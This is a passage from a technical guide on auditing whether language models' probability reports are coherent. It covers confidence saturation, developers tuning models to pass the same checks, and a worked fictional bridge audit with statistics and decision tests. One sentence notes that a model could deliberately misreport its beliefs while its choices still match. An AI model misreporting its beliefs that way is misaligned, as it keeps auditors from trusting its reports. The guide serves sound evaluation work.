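Saturation, where nearly all reports are close to 0 or 1, is harder to notice. Matta and colleagues compared Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking's written confidence with the frequency of its sampled answers:

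| | Written confidence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| More confidence in a two-step question than in its second step alone | 4.9% of questions | 31.0% of questions |
| Average change after a paraphrase | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Written confidence looks far better on the first two rows, which test consistency. But it is barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the last two rows show by comparing confidence with the truth. Its consistency comes from the same near-certainty that let it satisfy the product rule.

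Matta and colleagues conclude that the 31% reflects incoherence in the model itself. They also give a sensible rule that incoherence should be attributed to the model's beliefs only if the readout stays the same when the wording changes. The frequencies don't meet this condition, because paraphrases changed them by 0.163 on average.

The comparison can also make coherent beliefs look incoherent. Suppose a question asks who is married to the director of a certain film. Bea directed it, but the model assigns high probabilities to Ana having directed it and to a particular person being Ana's spouse, so it gives its answer 0.90. The easier version asks who is married to Bea. The model has little information about Bea and gives its answer 0.40. Confidence is lower on the easier question, but both numbers fit a single coherent set of probabilities in which Bea probably didn't direct the film. Some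 of the 31% may therefore reflect mistaken but coherent beliefs.

Dragonevskiy found saturation in Qwen2.5-7B as its developers released it, before any training for coherence. The model's median violation across several logical rules was 0.0001. To see how confident the answers were, Dragonevskiy used the score

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{H(0.5)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0 for a report of 0.5 and 1 for a report of 0 or 1. The model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question. Even the least confident tenth of its answers began at scores of 0.70 to 0.94, and a score of 0.70 already corresponds to a report of about 0.05 or 0.95.

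Some of the questions were about invented people and objects, which makes saturation easier to detect. A model can know that one real mountain is higher than another, but it has no basis for certainty about two invented ones. SmolLM3-3B, from a different developer, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, while Qwen2.5-7B was nearly certain about both. Larger models may therefore appear more coherent partly because they are more confident without justification.

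### Models patched or trained to pass

An audit can also mislead if developers have optimized a model for the same checks. One example is ArbitrageForecaster, which Paleka and colleagues built to adjust a model's answers. Given a question, it writes related questions and asks the underlying model about all of them. It then treats the answers as prices, finds the coherent probabilities to which a trader would move them, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. It can repeat the process on its adjusted answers or with new related questions.

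The table shows average violations for GPT-4o mini on news questions, before adjustment and after four rounds aimed at a single rule:

| | No adjustment | Complement rule | Paraphrase rule | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement violation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase violation | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Conjunction violation | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
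| Product violation | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

After the four rounds on the complement rule, the share of conjunction checks that failed had risen from 20% to 65%, and the forecasts had become less accurate. An auditor who checked only complements would miss both changes.

Repairing each statement-negation pair separately can create a conjunction error. Suppose a model reports 0.20 for A and 0.80 for "not A". These sum to 1, so they need no repair. For "A and B" it reports 0.10, and for the negation of "A and B" it reports 0.60, which implies 0.40 for "A and B". Averaging 0.10 and 0.40 on the log-odds scale gives about 0.21. After the repair, "A and B" has a higher probability than A, though it had a lower one in the model's direct answers.

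The adjustment for total probability was an exception, as it lowered the average violation of all ten rules, perhaps because each round added the answer to a new related question. But the share of complement pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues don't think the gains in accuracy, or on rules the system hadn't targeted, are reliable.

Training can have a similar effect. In Dragonevskiy's first four runs penalizing Qwen2.5-1.5B for inconsistency, the median violation on negated statements fell from 0.331 to 0.003, but average accuracy on questions that required chaining several comparisons fell from 95% to 70%. The training produced reports near 0.5 and also extreme reports that agreed with one another but were no longer related to the facts.

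Adding the penalty for errors on known facts largely fixed this in the small model but worked less reliably in Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the larger model's median violation on negated statements was 0.000 in all four runs, yet one run got only 51% of factual questions right. Four later runs with different settings avoided this collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the fix is reliable.

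The improvement did carry over to some phrases and rules that Dragonevskiy hadn't used in training. Phi-3.5-mini, from a second model family, had a median violation of 0.0052 on a new phrase for negation, compared with 0.126 without the consistency penalty. On the phrase used in training, the violation was under 0.00001, so part of the gain was specific to the wording. The small Qwen model also became more consistent on chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C", which weren't among the training checks. A pass after such training can reflect a real change, but the auditor has to test the model with rules and phrases that the developer didn't use, and check its answers against known facts.

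### Evidence that would justify the verdict

Before attributing a gap to incoherent beliefs, an auditor needs to see it in the same direction under readouts that really differ. The reports also have to predict the model's choices reasonably well, since otherwise there is little reason to treat them as beliefs. Finally, those choices have to conflict with each other.

For the bill, the auditor can offer the model tickets that pay 1.00, in separate sessions with no earlier report in view. A ticket on "passes" costs 0.60, and a ticket on "does not pass" costs 0.46. Each price lies between the model's report and the value that would make the pair coherent:

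| Probabilities behind the choices | "Passes" at 0.60 | "Does not pass" at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.48 | Buys | Buys |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Declines | Declines |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | Buys | Declines |

A model that buys both tickets pays 1.06 for a certain 1.00. It might do this because it tends to accept bets, so the auditor also offers tickets at 0.53 on heads and on tails of a fair coin. A model that buys both of those has a problem with betting in general. Because the differences between the prices and the probabilities are small, the auditor needs many repeats and a range of prices. The auditor should also test a decision that isn't a bet, such as whether to pay for a precaution with stated costs.

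The verdict then depends on how the reports and the choices compare:

| Reports | Choices | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Fit one set of probabilities | The model misreports whatever guides its choices |
| Conflict | Conflict in the same direction and by a similar amount | Belief incoherence |
| Conflict | Conflict in a different way | Persistent inconsistency, with no sign of a shared belief behind it |
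| Sum to one | Conflict | The check on the reports was a false pass |

People who think reports are only outputs will prefer to call the second row inconsistent behavior. Either way, the user can't remove the problem by changing the readout. People who think of belief as an internal state will also want a probe that shows the same gap and an intervention that changes both the reports and the choices.

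Yamin et al. and Pal et al. show that researchers can compare models' reported probabilities with the models' choices on a large scale. Neither study tested choices about both an event and its complement, so neither can establish that the models it covered have incoherent beliefs.

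## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The audit in this section and its numbers are fictional. A construction firm asks a model for the probability that a bridge will open by 31 March and gets 0.62. In a separate session it asks for the probability that the bridge will open after 31 March and gets 0.22, so the two reports sum to 0.84.

That sum can be below 1 without a violation because the bridge might never open. The two reports are coherent if the model gives that outcome the remaining 0.16. The auditor replaces the second question with "the bridge does not open by 31 March" and gets 0.48. Exactly one of the two statements must now be true, so the reports should sum to 1. They sum to 1.10, which is a real violation of 0.10.

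### Repeats and wordings

The auditor writes three wordings of the corrected pair and asks each question four times per wording. That takes 24 calls, each in a fresh session with only the project's schedule in the prompt. The auditor excludes the pair that prompted the audit from the data, because people tend to investigate pairs whose gaps happen to be large.

The mean gaps for the three wordings are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09, which average 0.09. Within a wording, a single gap has a standard deviation of 0.04. The variance of the three wording means is

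$$\frac{0.03^2 + (-0.03)^2 + 0^2}{2} = 0.0009.$$

Repeat noise accounts for 0.04²/4, or 0.0004, of the 0.0009 variance. The remaining 0.0005 comes from wording, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.022. The standard error of the overall mean is √(0.0009/3), or about 0.017.

To get a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies the standard error by 4.30, because three wordings leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much wordings vary. With many wordings, the multiplier would be 1.96. With the 4.30 multiplier, the interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.165. Treating the 12 gaps as independent would give an interval of 0.06 to 0.12, which is far too narrow if wording affects the gaps.

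It is unclear here whether wording matters. If it had no effect, repeat noise alone would produce differences at least this large about 16% of the time. Variance estimates based on only a few wordings are imprecise. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, four prompts gave an estimated prompt variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent.

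More wordings would help the bridge audit much more than more repeats. If the noise stayed the same, other designs would give these intervals:

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Calls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 0.09 ± 0.075 |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.09 ± 0.056 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 0.09 ± 0.038 |
| 12 | 1 | 24 | 0.09 ± 0.029 |

Six wordings asked twice are the best choice for 24 calls, since a single repeat per wording can't separate the two kinds of noise.

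The mean gap exceeds both rounding limits, 0.01 for whole percentages and 0.05 for multiples of 0.05, but the lower end of its interval, 0.015, exceeds only the first. That is enough for this model because it reports whole percentages, such as 0.62 and 0.48. If it had reported only multiples of 0.05, the auditor would have needed the six-wording design, whose interval starts at 0.052.

### A second readout and a joint question

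The auditor next measures first-token probabilities for the same three wordings. The "yes" and "no" tokens together have at least 0.99 of the probability each time, so the probability on other tokens can shift a sum by at most 0.02.

| | Written-number gap | First-token gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Wording B | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Wording C | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
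| Mean | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.015 to 0.165 | −0.090 to 0.010 | 0.105 to 0.155 |

The first-token interval includes both zero and −0.09, so it doesn't establish that the first-token reports are coherent. To call them coherent, the auditor needs an equivalence bound, such as ±0.02, and an interval that lies entirely inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that fixes such bounds in advance. It also keeps that method's null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A coherence auditor can run a similar test by treating two runs of one question as different questions. If a systematic difference appears, the software or the schedule of calls is at fault.

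The difference between the readouts is clearer than either gap, because subtracting one gap from the other for each wording removes the variation that both readouts share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison when two models answer the same questions. Here, the readouts disagree by at least 0.10, although the instruction that comes with each readout could be the cause.

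Finally, the auditor asks for both probabilities in one reply and gets 0.58 and 0.42, which sum to one. The model can apply the complement rule when both statements are in the same prompt, but this doesn't show which of its separate answers was wrong.

### The verdict and the next test

The gap in the written numbers remains after the auditor corrects the question, allows for rounding, repeats the calls and changes the wording, so it is a persistent inconsistency under the written-number readout. Anyone who asks one question at a time will still get inconsistent numbers, regardless of the joint answer.

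These results don't yet establish that the model's beliefs are incoherent. The first-token reports don't show the same excess and may show a shortfall instead, and nobody has tested how the model acts. In the meantime, the firm should use one question form and check how accurate the model's answers to it are on projects that have already finished or missed their dates.

The next step is to test decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe the same choice in three ways: as a stated probability threshold, as a bet, and as a pair of error costs. If a correct bet gains $r$ times what a wrong one loses, somebody who maximizes the expected result should accept when the probability is above

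$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

For the bridge, the auditor can use a threshold of 0.60 for one statement and 0.45 for the other:

| | "Opens by 31 March" | "Does not open by 31 March" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | Act above 0.60 | Act above 0.45 |
| Bet | Gain 2 or lose 3 | Gain 11 or lose 9 |
| Error costs | Failing to act wrongly costs 2, acting wrongly costs 3 | Failing to act wrongly costs 11, acting wrongly costs 9 |

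Reports of 0.62 and 0.48 favor acting in all six cases. No coherent pair of probabilities can favor acting in all six, because the two thresholds sum to 1.05. The auditor should also vary the thresholds to find where the model switches between acting and not acting. The choices match the written numbers if the switching points for the two statements sum to about 1.10, and the first-token probabilities if they sum to about 0.96.

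Using three descriptions guards against a misleading result. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, so a refused bet may be weak evidence about what a model believes. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models. In those models, one stated probability also achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, which is a good reason to compare stated probabilities with choices. Smolin and Wilder tested only decisions about the event itself, so the auditor has to add decisions about its complement.

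Even a match between reports and choices wouldn't rule out a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a revised account of their clinical study.

### How one different result would change the verdict

| Changed result | New verdict |
|---|---|
| A partial opening makes both statements true | No violation shown, because the questions overlap |
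| The wording means are 0.22, −0.04 and 0.09 | No persistent inconsistency shown, because the interval is −0.23 to 0.41 |
| The gap disappears when the auditor deletes an irrelevant "70%" from the prompt | Elicitation artifact |
| The first-token gap is 0.08 instead of −0.04 | Persistent inconsistency under both readouts, with choices still untested |
| The joint answers sum to 1.10 | Same verdict, but asking both questions together no longer helps the firm |
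| The model's switching points sum to 1.10 | Persistent inconsistency that also affects decisions, with the first-token result unexplained |

The second row has the same overall mean as the original data, so an auditor who reported only the mean would miss the change. For the audit to indicate belief incoherence, the first-token gap would have to change to about 0.09 and the choices would also have to conflict by a similar amount.

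### From one bridge to many events

The firm now wants to know whether the model's written numbers are inconsistent in general. The auditor prepares 200 pairs of questions, with five pairs from each of 40 construction projects.

The auditor first has to decide which questions the average gap should describe. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the population of similar questions. If the firm cares only about these 200 events, the uncertainty comes from differences in wording and noise between repeated runs. If it wants to predict how the model will do on next year's projects, the choice of events also adds uncertainty.

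Events from one project aren't independent, because the same strike or flood affects all of them. If the events' average gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, treating 200 events as independent gives a standard error of 0.10/√200, or 0.007. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a correction for repeated runs of one problem that also works for events in one project. It multiplies the variance by

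$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of events per project and $\rho$ is the correlation between their gaps. With five events and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises to 0.012. For a mean gap of 0.02, the 95% interval widens from 0.006 to 0.034 into −0.005 to 0.045. What looked like a general lean is now compatible with none. The effect can be as large in real data. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

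When projects differ in size, the auditor can compute the interval by resampling whole projects. Andrews and Sarkar resampled whole dates because two stocks on the same date share the same market. Potash resampled 83 tests that came from only 57 items, so those intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

Adding more events doesn't remove a wording effect that all of them share. If the wording component of 0.022 is common to every event, the standard error with three wordings stays above 0.022/√3, or 0.013, even with a million events. Spreading ten wordings across the events lowers this floor to 0.007. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a simulation of this problem using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals based on one prompt and one judge model were reasonably reliable with 100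 matches. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around the average for that one prompt and judge.

### Picking out individual events

The firm may also want a list of the events on which the model is inconsistent. If the auditor tests each of the 200 events at the usual 5% level, a perfectly coherent model will fail about ten of the tests.

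Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged events. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those the user might want to exclude.

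The bridge's p-value is about 0.035, far above the threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025. With three wordings and the same noise, an event would need a gap of about 1.09 to pass, and no gap can be larger than 1. Asking six wordings twice each would lower the required gap to about 0.14. Pooling the noise estimates from all 200 events would lower it to about 0.06, even with three wordings. Pooling works only if the events are about equally noisy, which is unlikely when some probabilities are near 0.5 and others are near 0 or 1.

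Comparisons between models need the same correction. Potash compared 21 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a larger mean residual than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the corrected p-value for the difference was 0.54.

### How many calls to buy

A fixed budget can pay for more events or for more repeats of each event. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precise average:

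$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance within an event}}{\text{variance between events}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new event}}{\text{cost of a repeat}}}$$

If every repeat uses a new wording, the variance within an event is 0.0005 + 0.0016, or 0.0021. The variance between events is 0.10², or 0.01. Suppose writing and checking a pair of questions costs $2.00, and asking both once costs $0.02. The best number of repeats is the square root of the variance ratio times the cost ratio, √(0.21 × 100), or about 4.6. If software can generate a reliable pair for $0.02, the formula gives 0.46, so the auditor should ask each pair once and spend the rest of the budget on new events.

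Repeats can't improve the average much in either case. Even with unlimited repeats, the variance would fall only from 0.0121 to 0.01, which would narrow the interval by 9%. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar limit of 14% for the median model on 99 programming problems. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot, mainly to find out how large each source of noise is.

The number of events depends on the smallest average gap that matters to the firm. For an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of 0.02, the auditor needs

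$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.01}{0.02^2} = 196$$

independent events. With five correlated events per project, that becomes about 590. Neither figure allows for a wording effect shared by all events.

Asking 590 pairs of questions in five wordings takes 5,900 calls. At the prices Potash paid, these would cost between about $2 and $260, depending on the model. Writing and checking the questions at $2.00 a pair would cost $1,180, so for most models the questions will cost more than the calls.

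### The sequence of decisions

| Check, in order | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does exactly one statement come true in every outcome? | Rewrite the questions and start again | Continue |
| Do the replies parse, and do the answer tokens hold nearly all the probability? | Repair the readout | Continue |
| Is the interval for the mean gap clear of zero and of the rounding limit? | Call the pair coherent if the interval is inside the equivalence bound; otherwise add wordings | Continue |
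| Does the gap remain in a prompt with only the necessary facts? | Elicitation artifact | Persistent inconsistency under this readout |
| Does a different readout give a gap of the same sign and similar size? | Limit the verdict to the first readout, and test which readout the model's choices follow | Test the model's choices |
| Do the choices conflict in the same direction and by a similar amount? | Persistent inconsistency, without a matching conflict in choices | Belief incoherence, if the readouts also agree |

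The joint question has no row because its result changes the advice to users and not the verdict.

### What an audit report must state

Several of these items come from the checklist in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

- The full text of every prompt and wording, the rules for settling each question, and how the auditor confirmed that the wordings were equivalent.
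- The model version, the dates of the calls, the sampling and reasoning settings, and whether the model had memory or search.
- Each readout, with its parsing rules, token mass and number of distinct values, and the share of unusable replies for each question form.
- The number of events, clusters, wordings and repeats, and whether the results describe only these events or a wider population.
- The signed and absolute gaps, the noise floor, the rounding limit, and the wording and repeat components, with intervals that respect the clusters.
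- The measure, the pass mark and the equivalence bound, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the answers.
- Every comparison the auditor made, and the correction for multiple comparisons.
- The results of joint questions and decision tests, or a statement that the auditor didn't run them.
- The verdict, with the readout, prompts and kinds of event to which it applies.
- Where other people can get the raw replies and the analysis code.
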